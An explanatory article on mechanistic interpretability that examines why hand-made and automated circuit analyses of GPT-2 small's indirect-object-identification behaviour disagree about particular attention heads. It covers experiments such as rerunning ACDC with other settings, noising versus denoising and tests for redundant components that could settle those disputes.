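# Follow-up experiments for settling whether a disputed circuit component is real

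## Circuits, and how two analyses of one model come to disagree

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. Much of it concerns language models, which take text and return a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. A *circuit* is a small set of a model's parts, and the connections among them, that researchers believe produces one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

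Researchers find circuits either by hand, running one experiment at a time and interpreting each result before choosing the next, or with a search algorithm that systematically tests the model's parts and connections and returns the ones that matter. Both kinds of analysis exist for a few behaviours of a few small models, and they do not always find the same parts. A *disputed component* is a part that only one of the two analyses includes in the circuit. Several experiments can give evidence about whether it belongs there, and they measure different things.

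### The transformer as a graph

Most of the worked cases come from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next, and later circuit work builds on that description. Every token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is just the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities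 by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results.

The layers come in two kinds. An attention layer consists of *attention heads* that work in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all, and "head 9.2" is head 2 in layer 9, counting both from zero. A head moves information from one position to another. It computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. The dot products of one position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, passed through a softmax, give a set of weights that sum to one, the *attention pattern*. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. The output at position *i* is therefore W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j, where x_j is the stream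 at position *j*, W_V x_j is the value there, and A_ij is the attention weight. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine how it is transformed. Researchers say that a head "attends to" a word when its weight on that word is large, and that it "writes" a name when the vector it adds raises that name's logit.

An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) follows each attention layer. It passes the vector at each position through a set of simple non-linear units and adds the result back to that vector. It processes each position separately, so it can transform information but cannot move it between positions.

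Outputs add up in the residual stream, so a head in layer 9 receives whatever a head in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between has cancelled it. Distant layers therefore count as directly connected, and one can draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the *components*, usually heads and MLP layers. An *edge* is a direct connection from one component to a later one, and a *path* is a chain of edges. A circuit is a subgraph. An earlier component can influence a head through the head's queries, keys or values, and a fine-grained graph gives each its own edge.

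### Patching, knockouts and two yardsticks

The basic experiment is *activation patching*. A component's activation is its output on a given input. The experimenter runs the model on one prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on a second prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the stored one, and sees how the output changes. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". A suitable *corrupted input* is the same sentence with three unrelated names, "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". It is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice, so nothing indicates which name should come next. A patch from the corrupted run into the clean one disturbs components that deal with the particular names and their repetition. It doesn't affect a component that only registers that a name should come next,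 since that is true of both sentences. The main caution in Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), is that a patch traces only the difference between the two prompts.

The direction of the patch matters too. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, and putting a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. For example, if either of two components is sufficient on its own, corrupting only one of them doesn't change the behaviour.

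A *knockout*, or ablation, is an attempt to switch a component off, and researchers use three replacements for its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses its output on another input, the same operation as patching from a corrupted prompt. Zero is an arbitrary value, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. They instead used means over prompts with three unrelated names, because an average over the ordinary prompts would have preserved the fact that some name is repeated, which was part of what they wanted to remove. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*,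 prefer resampling, arguing that zeros and averages both push the model into states that real inputs would not produce. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitKIT*, a paper on a software toolkit, cite earlier work in which changing the ablation reversed the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

Researchers commonly measure the size of an effect in two ways. The *logit difference* is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one, here Mary minus John. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The *KL divergence* compares whole distributions. It is the sum, over all tokens, of each token's probability in the original run times the logarithm of the ratio of its original probability to its new one. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

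Suppose the vocabulary has only three entries, and an experimenter patches one head and then another from the corrupted run into the clean run.

| Run | P(Mary) | P(John) | P(other) | Logit difference | KL divergence from the clean run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 2.48 | 0 |
| Head A patched | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Head B patched | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 3.22 | 0.05 |

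Patching head A lowers the logit difference by 1.79 and patching head B raises it by 0.73, so head A was supporting the right answer and head B was suppressing it. The KL divergence is positive in both cases, so it shows that the output changed but not whether it improved. It also picks up changes among tokens unrelated to the choice between the two names. Experts disagree on which metric to prefer. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics conflict, while Conmy and colleagues found the KL divergence the least flawed of those they tried.

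### The hand-made circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John is an example of *indirect object identification* (IOI), the task on which researchers have most often compared manual and automated analyses. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Three steps are enough to solve the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

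*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this kind of manual work as a loop in which researchers inspect activations, guess which components matter, intervene on them, measure the effect, and revise the guess until the subgraph stops changing. Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards, looking first for heads that act on the output directly, then for heads that act on those, and so on. They found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes.

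| Class | Heads | Role according to Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the end of the prompt, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the Name Movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second occurrence of a name, attend to the first and signal the repetition |
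| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same signal by another route, through the token after the first occurrence |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the name onto the token after it, where the Induction Heads pick it up |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name when the regular Name Movers are knocked out |

They also proposed three criteria for judging such a circuit. *Faithfulness* means that the circuit performs like the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out, and theirs reached 87% of the model's logit difference. *Minimality* means that every part contributes. For each head, they found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing that head too changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. *Completeness* means that the circuit and the model still behave alike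 after the same heads are removed from both, and here their circuit did poorly. The two stayed close when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up one whole class, but a greedy search found sets whose removal made their logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. The hand-made circuit therefore left out something that the model uses.

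Two features of the procedure affect what an omission from this list means. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on MLP layers in their search, so those layers kept running normally whatever happened to the heads. In a separate check, they found that knocking out any single MLP layer except the first did little, but that knocking out all the MLP layers after the first pushed the logit difference down to −1.1. The MLP layers are therefore missing from the circuit because the search did not cover them, which is no evidence that they contribute nothing. The hand-made circuit also depends on cut-offs. Its eight Backup Name Movers are the heads outside the other classes whose effect exceeded 2%, a threshold that Wang and colleagues describe as arbitrary.

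### The ACDC search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the most laborious part of that loop, the long series of patches used to remove unneeded connections. It takes a graph of the model, a set of task prompts with a corrupted partner for each, and a threshold τ. Conmy and colleagues define it as follows.

1. Take the whole graph as the current subgraph, and order its components from the output back to the input.
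2. Start at the output and pick one edge that leads into it. Remove the edge provisionally, by replacing whatever passes along it with its value on the corrupted prompt. Edges that the search has already removed stay corrupted.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced subgraph, averaged over the prompts, and subtract the value from before the removal.
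4. If the rise is smaller than τ, the removal is permanent. If it reaches τ, put the edge back.
5. Do the same for every other edge into that component, then move to the next component towards the input, until none remain.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.20. Removing one edge raises the divergence to 0.23. This increase of 0.03 is less than τ, so the edge stays out and 0.23 becomes the new baseline. Removing the next edge raises the divergence to 0.31. This increase of 0.08 is more than τ, so that edge is kept.

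The comparison in step 3 is always with the subgraph left by the earlier removals. Whether an edge is kept can therefore depend on which edges have already been removed, and Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which the search visited edges affected the result on one of their tasks. Small losses also add up, since each removal only has to stay under τ by itself. The search removes edges rather than heads, so a head is in the resulting circuit if edges through it have survived.

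For their main IOI run they set τ to 0.0575, used 50 prompts from a single template, and did not separate queries, keys and values. The run took eight minutes on one graphics processor. It returned nine heads, every one of them among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, and the nine were enough to perform the task. (The appendix to the ACDC paper contradicts itself on the details. One passage counts Previous Token Heads among the nine, and another gives them as missing.)

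ACDC runs the model again for every edge it tests. Its successors avoid this by using gradients. They estimate the effects of patching all edges at once by multiplying the change a patch would make to each edge by the metric's sensitivity to that edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced the first of these methods, edge attribution patching, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total. The estimates are rough, and on a small model that completes Python documentation they correlated only weakly with the effects of real patches (R² = 0.27), although the method still matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC overall. *Beyond Patching* (2026) attributes some of the error to taking the gradient at a single point, which underestimates an edge's effect where the metric is locally flat. The variant EAP-IG therefore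 averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean activations.

### The two directions of disagreement

A search can include a component that the hand analysis lacks, or omit one that the hand analysis contains, and both have happened with the IOI circuit.

When Conmy and colleagues lowered τ to 0.00398 on the fine-grained graph, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. These ran through several heads that nobody had documented for the task, including 9.2 and 11.11.

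The omitted heads are 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers. They were not among the nine heads found in the main run, and the search found them only at very small thresholds. When it used logit difference as its metric, it did not find them at any threshold. In the hand analysis, however, these two heads and the Name Movers had the strongest direct effects on the logit difference of any heads in the model. The two disagreements are also linked, because the run with a threshold low enough to include the negative heads also included 9.2 and 11.11.

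Newer methods still disagree about which components belong in a circuit. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that edge attribution patching, when set to return a very sparse circuit, fails to recover all the S-Inhibition Heads, which act together and score low individually. The paper's hybrid method, which uses the gradient scores only for a first pass that keeps many edges, kept all four heads.

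Researchers usually treat the hand-made circuit as the truth and score the search against it, with a credit for each listed edge or head that it recovers and a penalty for each extra one. This scoring counts head 9.2 as a false positive and the absence of head 10.7 as a miss, which settles the dispute without an experiment. *S^3martCirc* (2026), for example, reports the percentage of the original IOI circuit that each method recovers and calls that circuit the ground truth. But Conmy and colleagues, who scored their own algorithm this way, warn that circuits reported by people probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones. The warning applies especially to edges. Wang and colleagues published a list of heads and a diagram of how the classes of heads connect. To turn this into a target for the search, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the classes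 it feeds, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLP layers. The result has 1,041 edges, many of which were included because of this rule and not because anyone tested them individually. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead tests the published IOI circuit, finds that it fails to reproduce the model's errors, and searches for additional heads that would fix this.

The two analyses also used different experiments, which is a more ordinary reason for caution. One used 15 templates and the other used one. One counted a head separately at each token position, so the same head could be in the circuit at one word and out of it at another, while the other treated the head as a whole. One knocked out components by replacing their outputs with averages and measured logit difference, while the other used resampled outputs and measured KL divergence. One left the MLP layers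 intact, while the other included them in its graph. Any of these differences could make two analyses disagree even if both are correct about what they measured.

### Four questions inside "is it real?"

The question of whether head 9.2 is really part of the IOI circuit includes at least four separate questions, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

Knockouts test whether a component affects the output. A component's *total effect* is its effect along all its paths together. Patching the negative heads changed the logit difference enough to leave little doubt that they have an effect. The search gives only weak evidence of an effect for head 9.2. Removing at least one edge touching it raised the KL divergence by at least 0.00398, on 50 prompts from one template, in a model that the search had already partly corrupted. That figure is about one fourteenth of the threshold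 at which ACDC returned its nine heads. Someone who says that head 9.2 has an effect may not disagree on any fact with someone who says that it has no effect worth listing.

A component may affect the output without passing through any other head, which is its *direct effect*, or by changing what later heads do. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot tell apart. In one, component A influences the output only through component B. In the other, A influences the output directly while B amplifies or cancels part of A's signal. Patching one path at a time distinguishes them. The S-Inhibition Heads influence the answer largely through the queries of the Name Movers, so an analyst who measured only direct effects could reasonably leave them out of the circuit.

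Knowing a component's effect and path does not establish what it computes. Before the IOI work, induction heads were known for continuing repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, they raise the score of B when A appears again. Wang and colleagues found that in the IOI circuit, the output of these heads instead serves as a pointer to the position where the repeated name first occurred, but they did not investigate how this works. Two analysts could therefore agree that head 5.5, an induction head, belongs in the circuit but disagree about what it computes. ACDC cannot resolve this disagreement because it returns a subgraph and leaves the researcher to interpret each part.

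With 32,923 edges to choose from and a threshold that the user can set freely, a search can return a subgraph from almost any network, even one with no circuit to find. Conmy and colleagues checked for this on a different task by running ACDC and two older methods on networks whose weights they had scrambled. All three methods matched the trained network much more closely than the scrambled one, but in some settings the two older methods also found subgraphs that fitted the scrambled network, which suggests that they are more prone to report circuits that do not exist. Seth and colleagues' toolkit includes a related check, which compares a circuit's score with the scores of random subgraphs of the same size. Even if the 443 edges together passed such a check, the rise of 0.004 at head 9.2 might still be no more than one would see at a head picked at random.

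## Rerunning the search with other settings

Repeating a search usually takes little time. The ACDC run that returned nine heads for the IOI task took eight minutes. When Seth and colleagues timed six discovery methods on GPT-2 small, five finished in under two and a half minutes, including evaluation, while ACDC took 55 minutes in their setup. Other follow-up experiments need more design and interpretation, so it makes sense to check first whether the two analyses conflict only because they used different settings. An experimenter can move the search's settings towards those of the hand analysis, one at a time, and note when the disputed component enters or leaves the circuit.

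Researchers can easily change two settings at once without noticing. ACDC's IOI circuit lacks head 9.2 at a threshold τ of 0.0575 and contains it at 0.00398, but the two runs also used different graphs. Conmy and colleagues treated each head as one unit in the first run and gave its queries, keys and values separate edges in the second. The finer graph can exclude a head by dividing its effect among more edges, each of which must reach τ alone, or include one by exposing effects that cancelled out when the three inputs were combined. Running the finer graph at 0.0575 would separate the effect of the threshold from that of the graph.

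### Threshold and metric

The most informative result of varying τ is the highest threshold at which a disputed component stays in the circuit. Two runs are not enough to find this, because a component can be in the circuit at a high threshold and out of it at a lower one. A high threshold removes more edges early in the search, and an edge can become indispensable once the alternative route is gone. Very low thresholds also make the choice of prompts matter more. The IOI runs used 50 prompts, and an edge that raised the KL divergence by 0.004 on those might not reach the threshold on another 50, so the experimenter should repeat the run with fresh prompts.

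The choice of metric can make the search exclude a component at every threshold. ACDC drops an edge when doing so raises the loss by less than τ. If the metric is the logit difference, the loss is its negative. In the earlier example with a three-entry vocabulary, patching head B raised the logit difference by 0.73, so the loss fell and ACDC would drop the head at any positive τ. The same patch raises the KL divergence by 0.05, so a search using that metric would drop the head at τ = 0.0575 but keep it at τ = 0.00398.

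This is why the logit-difference runs never found the Negative Name Movers (heads 10.7 and 11.10), and why their absence is not evidence against them.

Conmy and colleagues considered two repairs that still use the logit difference. The first penalises any departure from the full model's value, in either direction, but it was unstable. During a single run of an early version, the subgraph's logit difference went as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5, and whenever it was above the model's value, the search discarded components it would otherwise have kept. The second counts the absolute size of each change, which should protect negative heads, but it matched the hand-made circuit even less well than the plain logit difference. Maximising the logit difference also produced some small subgraphs with values above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same task. Such subgraphs score higher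 than the model but are poor descriptions of how it does the task.

Conmy and colleagues also measured how much the choices of metric and knockout matter together. They varied how strict each search was, compared the edges it returned with those of the hand-made IOI circuit, and summarised the result as an area under a curve. A perfect ordering of the edges scores 1. A random ordering scores about 0.5, or somewhat less because they joined the points on the curve pessimistically. The second method in the table, Subnetwork Probing, learns by gradient descent which components to switch off.

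| Metric | Replacement for removed parts | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | Output on a corrupted prompt | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Logit difference | Output on a corrupted prompt | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Logit difference | Zeros | 0.45 | 0.39 |

With the wrong pair of settings, either search agrees with the hand analysis no better than chance. The hand analysis used logit difference, but giving the search the same metric made the agreement worse. This is because Wang and colleagues examined both components that raise the logit difference and components that lower it, whereas the search keeps only those that raise it.

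### Corrupted inputs and knockouts

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can detect. The IOI runs used corrupted prompts with three new names. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on fast approximations to patching, used a pair of prompts that both begin "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar" and differ only in whether Michael or Ashley then gives the drink. Because the model processes text from left to right, every activation up to the comma is identical in the two runs, and patching any of them has no effect. A head that acts on the first two names at those positions would appear to have no effect with this pair, but might appear important with three new names.

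The replacement value matters for a similar reason. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses the edge from the input to the second-layer attention head only for the position of each token. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys that information, so the edge appears necessary. But the edge appears idle when the replacement comes from another input, because the third token is third in both inputs and the output doesn't change.

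Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the true circuit, and their searches, run with resampled values, failed to recover that circuit fully. Miller and colleagues rescored the searches against the edges that resampling requires, on this model and on a second one that reverses lists. All three methods they tried then recovered the circuits perfectly. The earlier searches had fallen short because the answer key was not based on resampling.

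The same ambiguity exists in the IOI task, for which nobody knows the correct circuit. Miller and colleagues suggest ablating with zeros if the researcher wants the circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next, and with averages if the researcher takes that for granted and wants only the part that chooses between the names. A head that registers that a name is due belongs only in the first circuit. If two analysts dispute such a head, they need to agree on the task before further experiments on the head will help.

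Miller and colleagues also tested how much these choices affect the faithfulness score of a fixed circuit. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The published score of 87% for the IOI circuit came from replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages and treating each token position separately. Cutting edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% when token positions were distinguished, even though this version of the test comes closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. Resampled values gave lower scores than averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for heads. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score, and using more prompts to compute the averages raised it.

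The circuit's score even depended on whether the averaging across prompts came before or after the percentages were calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 divided by 2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores for the same circuit when they calculated percentages first. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a component that matters for only some prompts may not show up in an average.

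These scores describe whole circuits, but they influence decisions about single components. At 87%, an analyst looks for missing parts that support the right answer, but a score well above 100% is a reason to look for missing parts that suppress it.

Newer methods have not removed this sensitivity. In Seth and colleagues' comparison on the IOI task, two gradient-based methods, EAP and EAP-GP, both found circuits that scored a perfect 1.00 when everything outside them took its corrupted value. When everything outside was set to zero instead, EAP's circuit scored 0.88 and EAP-GP's scored 0.22. The researchers also ran a third method, EAP-IG, on two tasks in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Its circuits scored between 0.91 and 1.00 with corrupted values, but between 0.24 and 1.00 with zeros.

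### What counts as a part

ACDC selects edges, while the hand analysis lists heads, and converting one into the other can create a disagreement. Seth and colleagues needed circuits of equal size for their comparison, so they projected ACDC's edges onto a fixed number of components. Only two of the top fifteen components were among the fifteen heads they took from the standard IOI list. Fifteen components picked at random would include 1.4 of those heads on average. But in Conmy and colleagues' own run, every head ACDC found was in the hand-made circuit. Seth and colleagues attribute their poor result to the projection, not the search. That seems right given the earlier run, although they did not test it separately.

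Conversion can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares two ways of testing a set of edges. The stricter test keeps only those edges, while the looser one keeps every outgoing connection of any component that is the source of at least one of them. The looser test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. So when a disputed head is in a circuit because one of its edges survived, the result of a head-level test also reflects all the head's other connections. Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit in the terms in which it was stated, edges with edges and positions with positions.

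ACDC's IOI graph does not separate a head's effects by token position, so a head that helps at one position and hurts at another may have little net effect. Giving each position its own node would reveal this, but it multiplies the number of edges to test, so Conmy and colleagues avoided it on a task with long prompts.

The largest difference in scope is that the hand analysis left the MLP layers out of its search. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues counted the MLP layers as part of the direct connections between heads because the task seemed to consist only of moving information between tokens. A search that includes MLP layers in its graph can therefore return components that the hand analysis could not have listed.

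One of the six methods that Seth and colleagues compared, CD-T (contextual decomposition for transformers), did so to an extreme degree. It splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and follows both through the model, without patching or corrupted prompts. Its IOI circuit scored 0.89 when everything outside it was given corrupted values and 1.00 when everything outside it was set to zero. Yet its top fifteen components were all twelve of GPT-2 small's MLP layers and three heads that are not on the standard list.

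Seth and colleagues describe this as a faithful circuit that shares no heads with the standard one. The lack of overlap holds only for the top fifteen components, and the faithfulness scores probably came from a much larger circuit. In another of their experiments, the same sparsity setting kept 70% of all components, which in GPT-2 small would be about 109 of 156. A circuit of that size would include at least 97 of the 144 heads, so it could hardly avoid the standard ones. The result also comes from a single random seed. It shows that a method's highest-ranked components can differ completely from the hand-made list when the two analyses had different parts to choose from, but not that GPT-2 small can do the task without the Name Movers. Twelve of CD-T's fifteen choices are MLP layers, which the hand analysis left running and did not consider as candidates, so only the three heads contradict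 that analysis. Repeating the search with the MLP layers left running would show which heads CD-T then ranks highest.

### Estimates in place of patches

When the search estimates effects from gradients, it can miss a component because the estimate was wrong. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component with activation n on a metric L as (n_corrupted − n_clean) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken at the clean activation. This would be exact if the rest of the model were linear. Kramár and colleagues studied models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters and identified two ways the estimate can be far too small.

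The first is saturation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and on the clean prompt the first token's score exceeds the second's by 8. The softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.9997, and its slope there is only 0.0003. If the corrupted query makes the two scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of 8 × 0.0003, which is less than 0.003. The estimate is too small by a factor of nearly 200, and the head looks irrelevant because nearly all its attention was on one token. Kramár and colleagues found many such false negatives among queries and keys. They fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after it.

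The second is cancellation. A component may raise the metric by 1.00 directly and lower it by 0.90 through later components, for a true total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a tenth, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To make such cancellation less likely, Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This corrected the worst misses among MLP neurons. In two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation, but the third neuron had no direct effect, so cancellation does not explain every miss. They also found that cancellation depended heavily on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem.

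A disputed component needs neither correction. Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide which components to patch first, and then actually patch those. This exposes false positives with little compute, but finding every false negative would mean patching everything, which the estimates were meant to avoid. In a dispute, the experimenter already knows which component to test, because the other analysis found it. The experimenter can patch it exactly, which takes three runs for each pair of prompts. A large effect would show that the omission was an approximation error, and a small one would rule that explanation out.

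### Other prompts, other circuits

A search can also return a different circuit when only the input data changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task in which the input contains a sequence such as A B C D and later A B C, and the model should produce D. Four sets of inputs each used tokens from one band of frequency in the training data, and a fifth, mixed set served as a control. Running ACDC three times on each set, for five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

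The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences are weak evidence that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms. Edges found only with one band also improved performance on the others, and a core of edges shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Repeated runs within one band also gave different circuits. The paper's explanation is that many subgraphs can do the same job, and small differences in the data affect which one a greedy search finds.

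To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. The tests detected the difference, so an inability to detect differences doesn't fully explain the negative result for the frequency bands. However, the tests could have missed very small advantages in accuracy (below about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model), and they did not examine single token positions.

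One run is therefore only a sample of the circuits the search can find. A disputed component that appears in nine runs out of ten has a much stronger claim to being real than one that appears in two, and the paper recommends keeping the edges that most runs select. But a component that few runs select may still matter, since the edges outside the shared core also improved performance. Some runs may have left those edges out because other edges could do the same job. The copying task is simpler than IOI, and it is uncertain how far the finding carries over. The paper does cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) in which circuits traced for individual IOI prompts fell into distinct families, which makes it risky to compare a search on one template with a hand analysis of fifteen.

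### When the disputed component reappears

Rerunning the search with other settings may bring the two analyses into agreement. If the component enters the circuit when the threshold is lowered, the analyses were consistent about its effect but used different cutoffs for how large an effect must be to include a component. If it enters once the search can choose from MLP layers, the analyses differed in scope. In both cases, it makes sense to report the circuit along with its settings, and nobody has to withdraw a finding.

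An experimenter may keep changing the settings until the search gives the desired answer. Two options each for the threshold, metric, corrupted input, knockout, level of detail, token positions and eligible parts already give 128 possible runs, and someone who wants head 9.2 in the circuit can probably find one that includes it. A rerun is better evidence when the experimenter chooses the settings beforehand, to match the other analysis, and reports every run.

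If the component is still missing from the circuit under matched settings, the disagreement is more likely to be about the model, though the order in which ACDC visited the edges may also explain its absence.

Reappearance is also very little evidence of a component's function. Head 9.2 stayed in the circuit at a threshold of 0.00398 because of a small shift in the output. That shift would occur if the head copied names, suppressed them, or did something unrelated to the choice between Mary and John that still affected the KL divergence. Rerunning the search at ten more thresholds would not distinguish between these possibilities.

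## Knocking out the component, alone and with others

Rerunning the search under different settings shows whether it still finds the disputed component. An experimenter can test whether the behaviour depends on that component by knocking it out and measuring the output.

If knocking out a component changes the output, the component probably contributes something on the prompts tested. An unchanged output is much weaker evidence that it contributes nothing, because a single knockout measures only what the component adds when all the others are in place. If another component supplies the same thing, the output can stay the same even though both are active.

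### Removing and restoring

Knocking out two components one at a time can suggest that neither matters, even when the result depends entirely on the pair. For example, suppose their outputs x and y are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later component combines them as an OR gate by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. With both inputs in place, the result is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. Removing either one gives 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, and removing both gives 1 − ReLU(1) = 0.

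By contrast, removing either input to an AND gate, ReLU(x + y − 1), changes the output from 1 to 0, so single knockouts find both inputs.

| Inputs | OR gate | AND gate | Plain sum, x + y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x = 1, y = 1 (clean run) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x = 0, y = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x = 0, y = 0 (corrupted run) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda call patching corrupted activations into a clean run *noising*, and the reverse *denoising*. If f is the function that combines the inputs, noising x has the effect f(1,1) − f(0,1), and denoising x has the effect f(1,0) − f(0,0). The noising effect minus the denoising effect is f(1,1) − f(0,1) − f(1,0) + f(0,0). This difference is −1 for the OR gate, +1 for the AND gate and 0 for the sum, so the two experiments agree only when the inputs contribute independently.

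Noising is the right test for a component that works only with others, and denoising is the right test for one that has a substitute. An experimenter usually doesn't know which applies to a disputed component, so they should run both. If both tests show an effect, the component probably contributes independently. An effect from only noising suggests that the component needs others to work, and an effect from only denoising suggests that it is redundant.

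Denoising can also miss necessary components when they form a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's clean output already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Denoising the head alone does not, because the word at the second position is still wrong. A disputed component early in a circuit, such as a Previous Token Head, can therefore be necessary and still show no effect when denoised.

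The choice of prompts can reduce this problem. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using corrupted prompts that differ only slightly from the clean ones, which makes denoising more sensitive and noising less so.

### What searches do with redundant components

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ACDC, which works by noising. They built a one-layer transformer with two constant-output heads and combined the outputs through an OR gate, an AND gate or a sum (which they call an ADDER gate). ACDC kept both inputs of the AND gate and of the sum, but only one input of the OR gate.

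ACDC keeps only one of the OR gate's two inputs because it removes them in sequence. Removing the first input changes nothing, so ACDC discards it permanently. Removing the second then lowers the result from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. If the order were reversed, it would keep the other input. Edge attribution patching kept neither OR input, because it estimates each input's effect with the other still in place, where the gradient is zero. EdgePruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to switch off, kept one input, and which one it kept depended on its starting values. When Chen and colleagues ran the same methods by denoising, all three found both OR inputs, but the failures now occurred on the AND gate.

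An OR gate needs only one of its inputs to give the right result, so a search for the smallest faithful circuit should discard the other. A component that the search leaves out may therefore still be active but redundant.

Chen and colleagues then ran each search in both directions on GPT-2 small. They labelled an edge AND if only the noising search kept it, OR if only the denoising search did, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels on the IOI task, they removed one or two edges into the same component, repeated this 30 times per component, and measured the KL divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more. Removing one OR edge did little, but the labelling almost guarantees this because the noising search had already dropped that edge. If one search returns many more edges than the other, ADDER edges are mislabelled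 as AND or OR, so the researchers matched the sizes of the two circuits.

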